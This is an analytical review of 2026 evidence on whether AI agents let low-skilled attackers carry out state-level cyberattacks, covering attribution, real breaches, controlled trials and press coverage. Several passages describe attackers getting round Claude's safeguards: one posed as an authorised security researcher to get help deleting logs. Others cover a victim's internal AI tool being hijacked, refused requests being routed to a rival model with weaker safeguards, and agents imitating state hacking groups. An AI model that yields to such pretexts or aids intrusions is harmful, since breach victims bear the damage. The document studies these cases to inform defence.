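Verizon had been sceptical that attackers' use of AI would measurably affect real incidents. It used Anthropic's data to check whether attackers sought AI's help with common or rare techniques. For each technique, Verizon counted how many of the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already used that technique. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the techniques were rare, with one example or none in the catalogue.

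This supports Anthropic's statement that the September attacks were mostly familiar. Many of these attackers could have found an existing tool for the same job without Claude, but they would still have had to choose it, make it work and understand the results. An agent can help with all of that. The method could not detect entirely new techniques because the researchers matched everything to a catalogue of known ones.

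Verizon also compared the data with its own breach records. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet the share of breaches that began with phishing had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that better English may not deceive more people. That is plausible, but the number of successful phishing attacks could still have grown if other kinds of break-in had grown at the same rate.

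Exploiting software flaws made up another 32 percent of those techniques, and its share of all breaches had risen from 18 to 32 percent in a year. Verizon calls this concerning. The two trends are consistent with each other, but they do not show that AI caused the rise.

Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "operational", meaning that attackers were automating and expanding their use of techniques defenders already knew how to detect. It also wrote that AI was letting less sophisticated attackers use these techniques. Its analysis supports the first conclusion better, since counting the tools for a technique doesn't show how skilled the person asking for help is. Verizon warned that its assessment might be out of date by publication. Its data ended in February 2026, and attackers have had better models since then.

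### How investigators identify an attacker

Attribution can mean linking two break-ins to the same group, showing that the group works for a state, or identifying its members. Investigators rarely do any of these from a single clue. Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, by the head of threat intelligence at an IT company, lists the evidence they combine: servers and other infrastructure, malware, choice of targets, working hours, traces of language, how someone types commands, and past behaviour. Security Boulevard's *Can AI Solve the Hacker Attribution Problem?* (2026) adds cultural idioms in code comments and whether the rhythm of the attacks suggests a professional operation or an opportunist.

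Suppose Fernhill's investigators find that the stolen customer records went to a server that a known gang used last year. The intruder was active during office hours in one time zone, and a comment in a script contains an idiom from a language spoken there. Each clue has another possible explanation, because different criminals rent the same servers, some people work at night, and anybody can paste in a foreign phrase. Together the clues are much more convincing, especially if the gang has robbed other retailers.

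The intruder's skill would help the investigators less. The use of an unknown software flaw might suggest a wealthy state, and the clumsy use of a public tool might suggest a beginner. But many states have skilled hackers, so skill alone could not identify which state was responsible. Even before AI agents, skill was not a dependable sign of a state, as Phineas Fisher's theft from Hacking Team in 2015 showed.

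AI also weakens some other clues to an attacker's identity. An agent can write fluently in a language its user barely knows. GTG-10007's agents kept looking for software flaws while their owners were away, so the timing of their activity would have been a poor guide to the owners' working hours. GTG-50020 and the hacktivist GTG-50029 both used public attack frameworks, although Anthropic found no connection between the two. Conscia argues that unrelated attackers using the same agent could leave similar traces because the agent made the same decision for both. Conscia offers no measurements to support this, but the shared frameworks make it plausible.

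### How Anthropic and Microsoft identified the Russian group

Anthropic's work on GTG-20006 shows how much evidence of an attacker's identity remains. Anthropic based its attribution on a Russian-speaking operator, the group's methods and targets, and agreement with public reporting about Midnight Blizzard. The targets were especially informative, because few criminals would spend months pursuing Ukrainian officials, European diplomats and makers of drone parts when there are easier ways to make money.

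Microsoft reached the same conclusion about the hotel Wi-Fi campaign. It cited similarities to an earlier Midnight Blizzard operation, including the same kind of phishing, similar ways of copying email, the use of messaging apps to contact victims, and a similar choice of targets. The two attributions are not fully independent, because Anthropic helped with Microsoft's investigation.

The most conspicuous technique in that campaign could have led investigators to the wrong agency. In April, Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) had described how Forest Blizzard, a group in Russian military intelligence, broke into home and small-office routers and redirected web address lookups. The hotel attackers also redirected lookups, but Midnight Blizzard belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft noticed the resemblance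 and gave more weight to the other evidence.

WithSecure, a Finnish security company, investigated a less skilled group it calls GreyVibe, which used AI heavily against Ukrainian targets. A WithSecure researcher says AI gave the group "a largely fresh operational profile", which made it harder to track. But AI also helped expose the group. WithSecure found design flaws in malware the group had probably written with a model's help, and these let the company watch the group's activity for months.

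SecurityWeek's *Russia-Linked ‘GreyVibe’ Attackers Use AI to Supercharge Cyberattacks* reports that researchers were confident the operators spoke Russian and worked in the Moscow time zone. They were less sure whether the group was criminal, state-run or a mixture. The group's use of AI had not hidden its language or working hours, but researchers could not determine from those clues what kind of group it was, which investigators might once have judged from the attackers' skill.

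### Can an AI agent imitate a state's hackers?

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested how closely AI agents could copy known groups. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the ATT&CK profiles of five state-linked groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean). They then set the agents against AI defenders on two simulated networks, for a total of 20 runs.

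On the simulated company network, between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. The closest match was to APT29, also known as Midnight Blizzard. But all five imitations began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, and they became distinguishable only after the agents got further in. The agents left few distinctive traces on the simulated military network because its well-separated parts stopped them from getting far.

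The researchers conclude that individuals can now act like well-known state groups and that this undermines attribution by technique. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the percentages do not show how well an ordinary intrusion would have matched the same profiles. It might have matched quite well, since these groups use many common techniques. The researchers also did not ask human analysts to identify the attackers.

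The imitations also lacked features an analyst would look for. The agents never used custom malware, encrypted their communications with their operators or tried to remove the evidence. APT29 has a reputation for staying hidden, whereas the agents' noisy scanning and password guessing often gave them away. A real impostor would also need to choose convincing targets and avoid servers that investigators could connect to somebody else.

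People created false trails without AI too. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces imitating a North Korean group, but Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Conscia warns that an agent could make such imitation easier and more consistent. Investigators would then have reason to put less trust in a close match to a published profile.

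### Is intent a better guide?

Intent is a useful guide when a group's targets make sense for only one kind of attacker, as with GTG-20006. But investigators can only infer intent from what a group attacks, what it takes and what it does with the results, and some groups have more than one aim. Balassone and colleagues describe the Chinese group they imitated, APT41, as a state-sponsored group that also steals for money. If such a group stole payment records, the theft could be espionage, crime or both.

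Attackers can also disguise their intent. In 2016 Russian military intelligence invented a supposed lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0 to leak documents from the American Democratic Party. Conversely, GTG-50029's campaign might have looked to an outside investigator like the work of an intelligence agency, because it involved an unknown WordPress flaw, 42 political targets and an effort to keep long-term access. Anthropic believes one hacktivist did it all. The political motive would not have ruled out a foreign state, which might have wanted to expose the same people.

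### What investigators lose

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of a weaker signal. Suppose states carry out 50 of 1,000 break-ins and criminals carry out the other 950. Before AI agents, half of the state attacks and 2 percent of the criminal ones looked sophisticated. That makes 25 state attacks and 19 criminal ones, so an attack that looked sophisticated had a 57 percent chance of coming from a state.

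Now suppose AI raises the sophisticated share to 80 percent of state attacks and 20 percent of criminal ones. There are then 40 sophisticated attacks by states and 190 by criminals, so the chance that a sophisticated attack came from a state falls to 17 percent. Sophistication is still some evidence of a state, because states commit only 5 percent of all the break-ins, but it is too weak a basis for naming one.

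Other evidence can make up much of the loss. Suppose states attack this kind of victim ten times as often as criminals do, however sophisticated the attack. The chance that the attacker is a state then rises to 68 percent. Under the old conditions, with the same two clues, it would have been 93 percent. To be as confident as before, the investigator needs more evidence, which takes time to collect and may be held by another organisation.

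Fernhill can lock out an intruder and change its passwords without knowing who is responsible. A government that wants to accuse another state needs much greater certainty. Conscia expects such judgements to depend more on the few organisations that can see activity across many victims, including AI companies. These companies can see a lot of detail. Anthropic's knowledge of GTG-10007, for example, included one student's job interviews. But stolen API keys can make it harder to tell who is using a model, and AI companies cannot see how people use open-weight models on private computers. Even when a company has records, outsiders will often have to rely on the company's account of who was behind an attack because they cannot examine the evidence.

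## Do outside investigations and controlled tests support the claim?

In early 2026, two careless attackers left their own files where strangers could read them, which let investigators outside Anthropic study how criminals used AI without relying on an AI company's logs. Microsoft's findings on the hotel Wi-Fi attack also came from outside Anthropic, but they concerned a skilled espionage group, so they can't be used to test the claim about skill.

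### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Amazon's security researchers found a publicly accessible server where an attacker had left malicious software and much of the rest of the operation, including AI-written attack plans, victims' settings and the source code of custom tools. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reconstructs the campaign from these files. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker who apparently wanted money got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network.

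The attacker got in by trying common passwords on firewalls whose management pages faced the internet and required only a password. Criminals have had software that does this for decades, so the attacker's next steps are better evidence about AI's role than the number of devices breached. The firewalls' settings contained further passwords and descriptions of the networks behind them. The attacker used these to enter several organisations, copy complete databases of account credentials, and target backup servers, which ransomware gangs often try to disable first.

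AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium, and its evidence is better than anything Anthropic has published about the skill of its attackers. The attacker's notes record repeated failures. Victims had already fixed the flaws the attacker tried to exploit, or ran software versions that never had them. The attacker could run standard hacking tools, but could not work out why an exploit had failed or find another way in when the plan did not fit the network. After these failures, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

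Failures like these show what the person could not do even with AI's help. That makes them much better evidence of low skill than the prompts that Guru and colleagues had Claude use to grade the owners of banned accounts.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote most of the tools and plans, and the attacker used another for help when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the attacker gave an AI service a full description of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining systems. AWS says so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced team of developers. But the tools were crude and broke in unusual situations.

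AWS concludes that the campaign's scale "would have previously required a significantly larger and more skilled team". Like Anthropic's similar statement, this is an expert's estimate. Unskilled criminals also had other help. In 2021 a disgruntled affiliate of the ransomware gang Conti leaked the gang's manual for recruits, which explained how to take over a company's network. Unlike a manual, an AI service can write a plan for the specific network under attack, but the attacker in this campaign still got stuck when the plan was wrong.

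The case is good evidence that someone of limited skill can use AI to break into many badly protected organisations and take over some of their networks. It is debatable whether that counts as a sophisticated attack, because AWS itself describes the attacker's progress inside the networks as "shallow". Amazon also has a financial interest in the subject. It sells security products, some of which the article recommends, and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, although Amazon does not say whose AI the attacker used.

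### The Mexican government breach

In the other set of files, researchers at Gambit Security, a start-up founded by veterans of an Israeli signals intelligence unit, found long conversations with Claude about breaking into the Mexican government's systems. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the material was publicly available, and the researchers found it while testing new ways to observe hackers.

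Gambit concluded that one attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* reports that AI helped with reconnaissance, exploits, running commands and analysing the stolen data. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) says the attacker stole 195 million records and 150 gigabytes of data, and took over hundreds of internal systems. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many of them probably appear more than once, for example in both tax records and voter lists.

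The trade publication SC Media reports that Claude identified 20 security flaws for an attacker who claimed to be hunting for bugs. Claude flagged the attacker's requests for help deleting logs, which would hide a break-in, but the attacker got around this by posing as an authorised security researcher.

If Claude found the flaws, it did work that usually takes a specialist. But Expert Insights reports that the attacker also used manual techniques, which suggests some hacking experience. Gambit's clearest finding was that AI shortened the intrusions. The case is therefore stronger evidence that AI reduces the time and labour an attack takes than that it reduces the skill required. The same is true of an August 2026 warning from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries* (Jones, 2026) reports that, according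 to Unit 42, attackers were already using AI to speed up attacks beyond what modern defences could handle.

Mexico's tax authority and its national electoral institute, two of the supposed victims of the Mexican breach, dismissed the report. Gambit had a reason to seek attention, because it announced its first findings on the same day as $61 million in funding, but public bodies also have a reason to deny losing millions of people's records. In Gambit's favour, it waited until April to publish the technical details so that those affected had time to respond. The conversations are good evidence of what the attacker asked Claude to do, but weaker evidence of what the attacker took.

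### Why a trial is a better test

A randomised trial can measure what people would have achieved without AI. Researchers recruit people whose experience they know, randomly divide them into two groups, let only one group use AI and give everyone the same task. If the groups are large enough, talent will be spread about evenly between them, so AI is the most likely explanation for a big difference in results. The researchers also see every failure, whereas the cases an AI company selects mostly involve people who had some success.

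*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a similar trial. Researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One group had the internet, and the other had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The researchers blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask an expert. AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of the tasks.

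That result provides little evidence about hacking in late 2026, because the models are old and laboratory work depends partly on manual skill. But researchers could use the same design for a cyber trial. They could give beginners a copy of the network at Fernhill (the invented chain of garden centres), let half of them use an AI agent, and count how many in each half reached the customer database. Nobody appears to have published a trial this strong in which complete beginners used current agents against a realistic network.

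### What RAND found in 2025 and 2026

The closest study, from the American research organisation RAND, is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It measured how much AI chatbots from August 2025 helped people with "capture the flag" hacking challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The participants, who had eight hours, included novices and people with technical training, a few of whom knew some cybersecurity.

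Most participants struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The apparent improvement from AI was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it.

A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a small benefit from the chatbots. Suppose three of 20 people with AI solve a challenge, and one of 20 without it. Even if AI made no difference, randomly dividing these 40 people into two equal groups would put at least three of the four successful ones in the AI group about 30 percent of the time. When nearly everyone fails, a trial needs many people to detect a small benefit. Still, if chatbots had turned novices into capable hackers, many more people with AI would have succeeded.

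A follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only occasionally, to deal with frozen processes. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same.

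Both the models and the way people used them changed between the two studies. Many of the 2025 participants may have got stuck running the commands a chatbot suggested or interpreting the results, both of which Claude Code did itself. We can't tell from RAND's results how much of the improvement came from better models rather than from letting them run commands themselves.

No novices took part in the follow-up. The researchers knew that the challenges had solutions, which may have made them more patient with the agent than a beginner would be. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the user also knows when the attack has worked because the hidden text appears. Someone attacking Fernhill would have no such signal and might believe an agent that wrongly reported success.

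One model also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had made on the same system. RAND warns that agents could similarly exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. This head start may also make at least one of the results look slightly better than it should.

The trial by Yu and colleagues fills part of this gap because it was randomised and had some people use an AI agent themselves. On average, they scored more than twice as much as people without one. But participants had varied experience, so the average doesn't show how much a complete beginner would gain.

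Other studies of beginners are weaker tests. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people of varying experience played cyber war games with either ChatGPT or search engines. That is the right kind of comparison, but today's models are far more capable. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 people, 22 of whom it classed as novices or as having no expertise. It examined what they thought of AI's help and how their results varied with their background, but neither shows how they would have done without AI. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent framework to try to approach the standard of a national competition, but a study of one student can't separate the framework's help from the student's talent.

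### What can the newest models do alone?

If an agent can carry out an attack without help, its user's skill matters less. On 1 December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the strongest evidence so far that agents can do this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network.

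AISI planted a weak route in its earlier networks for the models to find. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company, and an attack on it took 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

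| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

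AISI also found that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier tests. The FortiGate attacker lacked these abilities and could not adapt when the AI-written plans failed, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra could do the adapting itself.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had no security team to notice the intrusion during those 15 hours and stop it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they may have skipped some of the work of breaking in.

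### What can an unskilled person get from them?

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect public use. OpenAI's ordinary customers get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on. Safeguards can fail, as they did when attackers got Claude to work for them. But they still keep part of the skill barrier in place if getting around them takes persistence and some knowledge of what a real security tester would ask for.

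The test also left out much of what a criminal has to do. AISI's specialists supplied the target, the initial access and the software that ran the model. Fernhill's attacker would have to choose a victim, get initial access, hide the connection to the servers used in the attack and turn the stolen records into money. An agent could help with some of these steps, but AISI did not test them.

Money can replace some of the missing skill. In an earlier study of seven models, AISI found that letting a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its results by up to 59 percent. This required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator", who only had to pay for more computing. If this holds outside the laboratory, attackers may need less skill partly because they can spend more on computing, although an attempt costs only $168.

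With open-weight models, safeguards would no longer be an obstacle to attackers. Epoch AI estimated in October that these models were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. If that lag continues, around mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. In July AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its own estimate of the gap whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps in capability, including the one to GPT-5.5. By October GLM-5.3 had come close to GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, which makes the mid-2027 forecast more plausible.

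The security company Irregular tests how well AI models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent, but neither solved any in the top category, Elite. An attacker whose plan depends on a flaw that difficult to find probably still needs an expert.

### The Binance theft

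The largest known theft of 2026 took a lot of human effort. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, blamed North Koreans and called it the biggest cryptocurrency hack ever.

Binance said the operation began in June. The attackers used a sham job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two of its engineers' computers, and later emptied the accounts through a third engineer's computer. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that nearly all of this was traditional hacking: "None of it required a model". He thinks the only new element was that on 20 October the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers.

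Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial reason to stress fake interviews. His list of methods supports his point that the attackers could have managed without AI of their own, but it does not show that they did. North Koreans have used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs, and AI could just as easily have written the fake recruiter's messages. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, sees a larger role for AI. He told the Oxford Union that it was helping the people who attack cryptocurrency companies (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*).

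The theft is compatible with the claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, since experts can still carry out attacks that beginners have learned to do. It counts more against Anthropic's stronger statement that only intent now separates states from other attackers. If North Korea was responsible, a state sustained an operation for months and persuaded a well-paid engineer to trust a fake employer. Tests in which a model attacks a simulated network don't measure the ability to do these things.

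The hijacked tool suggests that a victim's own AI, as well as the attacker's, could lower the skill barrier. A company's internal AI tool may already have access to the company's systems and information about how they fit together, so an intruder who can give it instructions may not need to learn the network first. The Binance attackers were probably experts, so their theft does not show whether a novice could do this.

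### Why the results conflict

The FortiGate attacker gave up on well-protected systems in early 2026, while GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected system in all 12 of its runs that November. The difference is due partly to newer models and partly to how people used them. The FortiGate attacker relied on AI mostly for plans and tools and had to handle unexpected problems personally, while AISI's testers left the whole attack to the model. RAND's two studies show a similar contrast, as people using chatbots struggled in 2025 with the same challenges that an agent completed alone in 2026.

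The older evidence of what novices cannot do may therefore be out of date, but the newer evidence comes from specialists running agents under favourable conditions. The two kinds of evidence agree best on weakly protected systems. The FortiGate attacker got into such systems with limited skill, and RAND's agent solved the vulnerable challenges with prompts a beginner could have written. The evidence leaves the most doubt about well-run organisations whose staff monitor the network. To settle that, researchers would have to give beginners the public version of a current model, with its safeguards on, and have a security team try to stop them.

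## How did the security press and analysts interpret the report?

Journalists covering the report in September 2026 had less outside evidence to compare it with than readers have now. AISI, for example, published its Zero Energy results almost three months later. Most early articles relied on Anthropic's account but differed in how strongly they stated its central claim, which cases they put first and which caveats they repeated.

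### Has AI removed the skill gap or narrowed it?

CyberScoop, a news site for security professionals, published one of the strongest versions of the claim. Its article *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* opens by stating that AI "has removed the skill advantage" that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The Associated Press also described the change as one of skill, writing in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that elaborate cyberattacks "no longer require sophisticated skills". Both versions are narrower than Anthropic's claim, which also covers labour and tools.

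Other writers emphasised labour or cost. In *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, for the technology site SiliconANGLE, Riley (2026) wrote that AI had "absorbed the labor" that used to set state-backed teams apart. In *Anthropic report*, for Axios, Basu (2026) wrote that a handful of people could now do what once took "legions of spies, engineers or hackers". In *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*, Paganini (2026) wrote that AI lowers the cost of attacks.

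Martin was more cautious in The Record, writing that AI was narrowing the gap between state-backed groups and smaller operators by reducing the labour and expertise that complex campaigns need. The Next Web also wrote that the gap had "narrowed".

The evidence fits the claim that AI has "narrowed" the gap between beginners and state hackers better than the claim that AI has "removed" it. If AI had removed the gap, a beginner with an AI agent could do whatever state hackers can, but the attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in early 2026 gave up on well-protected networks even with AI's help. The gap narrows only if AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones. The Russian group GTG-20006 used Claude at almost every stage of its work, so beginners may be able to do much more than before without getting any closer to the best state groups.

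### Do the headlines match the cases?

SiliconANGLE's headline refers to "lone operators" in the plural, but Anthropic presents only one of the five main cyber cases, the hacktivist GTG-50029's campaign, as the work of one person. The card-shop owner frkoo may have worked alone to build a system for finding passwords, but Anthropic considers frkoo part of a larger criminal operation.

CyberScoop credits "two Chinese undergraduates" with running the system that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and The Next Web attributes the whole Chinese operation to two students. Anthropic identified two students among the operators of GTG-10007, but it describes a team running several projects at once. CyberScoop says later in its article that undergraduates were "partly" responsible, which is closer to Anthropic's account. The difference matters because someone else in a larger group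 may have supplied the expertise.

Riley correctly describes GTG-10007 as a group, but writes that it ran its exploit foundries "against about 50 organizations". That figure covers every organization the group targeted by any method. Anthropic mentions attempts to exploit the same kinds of equipment only at "multiple government organizations".

CyberScoop and The Next Web also make GTG-20006 sound like one person, but Anthropic calls the Russian speaker known as JackPoterz "one of the operators". Anthropic's wording makes this mistake easy, because it calls each group "the actor" and lists "a state espionage operator" beside the lone hacktivist.

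Some coverage also changed the meaning of Anthropic's numbers. CyberScoop wrote that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that the group had only scouted or planned to attack. Paganini wrote in a headline that hackers used Claude to search 1.8 million apps, but Anthropic does not say how much Claude contributed to frkoo's search.

Riley and The Next Web both accurately repeated Anthropic's summary, which said attackers had completed breaches "in two to three hours", but that summary was stronger than Anthropic's cases. In the three-hour case, the attacker took that long to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems and collected the data afterwards. In another case, Anthropic said only that bulk theft began within "hours" of the break-in.

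### What did each outlet put first, and what did it leave out?

The Record led with a Russian espionage group, a case that provides good evidence that AI saves labour but little evidence about unskilled attackers. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* led with the same group and with Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies were copying Claude. The article reported that attackers increasingly let AI carry out large parts of an attack, but did not mention the claim that they need less skill.

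The Associated Press began its coverage with research that could have led to biological weapons. Axios listed five cases, none from the report's cyber section. In one, a consultant in Mali relied mainly on Claude to engineer a system that could monitor 25 million phones. That case supports Basu's point about small numbers of people, but the consultant was building surveillance software, not breaking into a protected network.

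CyberScoop and the Associated Press included Anthropic's warning that its cases "aren't typical misuse", but The Record, Reuters, The Next Web and Axios left it out. Without it, a reader could easily mistake five unusual operations for typical criminal use of Claude. However, Martin pointed out that Anthropic had published no overall figures.

Martin and Riley included the statement that the attacks used familiar methods, and The Next Web conveyed it in a subheading. CyberScoop omitted it, so its phrase "state-level hacking campaigns" could suggest that criminals had acquired secret techniques. The caveat about familiar methods is probably the most useful one for a company deciding what to do next, because it means that protecting passwords and updating equipment still help.

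CyberScoop, The Record and the Associated Press did not mention that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. Reuters came closest, reporting that humans were often "overseers rather than hands-on operators". This description conveys how little work people did, but not Anthropic's view that they kept the decisions they cared about most.

The Associated Press also wrote that Anthropic had "blocked" each malicious activity it identified. Anthropic used the word "disrupted", and in several cyber cases it acted only after the attackers had taken data.

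Closing an account may not end the activity either. The Next Web reports that the surveillance system in Mali ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Basu reports that in another case, Claude refused to help researchers make a virus spread more easily, and their software sent the requests to a rival's model with weaker safeguards.

### What did named analysts think?

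Martin wrote that security experts had mostly praised the report, but quoted only one of them, David Agranovich. Agranovich was Russia director at the US National Security Council, later founded Meta's threat-disruption team, and now works on adversarial security at Google.

Agranovich compared AI to commercial spyware, which he said had also given state-grade abilities to people who could never have built them. The best-known example is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments so they could break into phones without needing the skill to write such software. The comparison fits the ransomware seller GTG-5004 well, who apparently could not write the product without Claude. It fits GTG-20006 less well, since Russian intelligence had been building its own tools for years.

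A spyware company also sells a finished product that its own experts maintain, whereas someone using an AI agent must direct it and notice when it is wrong. But spyware of this kind is expensive and its makers usually sell to governments, while almost anyone can afford an agent.

Agranovich also expected some journalists to report that Claude had been misused without adding that people knew this only because Anthropic had investigated. He warned that companies will "stop" if nobody rewards or requires such disclosures. Axios' headline the next day, "5 ways Claude was exploited for war, spying and repression", did not mention Anthropic's investigation, but the article explained that Anthropic had tracked and disrupted the activity and that AI companies can get an early view of new threats.

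Agranovich's warning is plausible, because a company that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds may appear to have a more dangerous product than one that never looks. But bad publicity had not stopped Anthropic so far. It published a longer and more detailed report ten months after its previous one was poorly received. Agranovich also has some stake in the matter, because Google competes with Anthropic, has invested billions of dollars in it and publishes its own reports on AI misuse.

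The Associated Press quoted John Thickstun, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University. He called it uncomfortable that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI must decide what counts as safe behaviour, making value judgments for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". This independent criticism concerns the companies' role and does not address whether attackers need less skill.

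Reuters and The Next Web quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. He is not an independent source, but his remarks help clarify what the company means. He told Axios in a separate interview that states conducting surveillance were "effectively automating parts of the job" without changing whom they target, which is a claim about labour. He told Reuters that models had become much better over the past year at tasks such as improving the software on a missile, which could reduce both the labour and the skill such work takes.

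Much of the remaining commentary restated Anthropic's findings. *Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings* (2026), published on the security writer Daniel Miessler's website, links each finding to its source passage. It is labelled as created by AI from a human's basic idea. It makes the long report easier to search but adds no evidence. Maier's newsletter article *AI in the Crosshairs* (2026) also summarises the report, and mentions the limits of what readers can learn from a "self-generated threat-intel effort".

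Companies that sell advice have a reason to stress the danger, as the research and advisory firm Forrester did a year earlier in its response to Anthropic's August 2025 report. In *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, Forrester wrote that "AI Scales Cybercrime Faster Than We Can Defend Against It" and described AI carrying out attacks "often without human intervention". But in the main case in Anthropic's report, a criminal directed Claude Code and gave it a file of preferred methods. Forrester's readers could therefore have thought AI acted more independently than the case justified.

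### Why was the reception cooler in November 2025?

Anthropic met much more scepticism when it published its account of the Chinese group GTG-1002. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, collects objections that independent researchers shared with Ars Technica, The Guardian and others. They agreed that AI could speed up some tasks, but said that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input. They also thought agents automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on a forum that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

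TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that experts thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the AI's autonomy and played down the human role. Not everyone was dismissive. The security podcast Risky Business called its episode on the subject *Anthropic's AI APT report is a big deal*. (APT is short for advanced persistent threat.)

The objection about what agents can do is out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in all 12 of its runs. Beaumont's remark is less dated, since Anthropic itself calls the 2026 attacks familiar. But their familiarity does not refute the claim about labour. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one method, and a criminal who can do that has gained a great deal even if defenders have seen the method before.

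Critics also pointed out that GTG-1002 had succeeded against only a few of roughly thirty targets. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI makes every attack work, but it matters less when attempts take few resources.

The complaint about missing detail was harder to answer. In November 2025 Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it had detected the attacks and linked them to China. It also published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack (such as the attackers' server addresses) that other security teams can look for.

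The September 2026 report supplied indicators for all five main cyber cases except GTG-10007. Martin contrasted this, and the depth of the analysis, with similar reports from OpenAI. If Fernhill, the invented chain of garden centres, found one of the listed addresses in its network records, it would have good reason to suspect a break-in, even if Anthropic had never told it about one. Security companies can also use the addresses to connect Anthropic's cases to attacks they have seen.

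Indicators cannot settle the argument about skill. A server's address, for example, does not show whether an expert or a beginner controlled it, or how much of the work Claude did. Indicators also become less useful as attackers move to new servers and, as GTG-20006 did, rebuild their malware.

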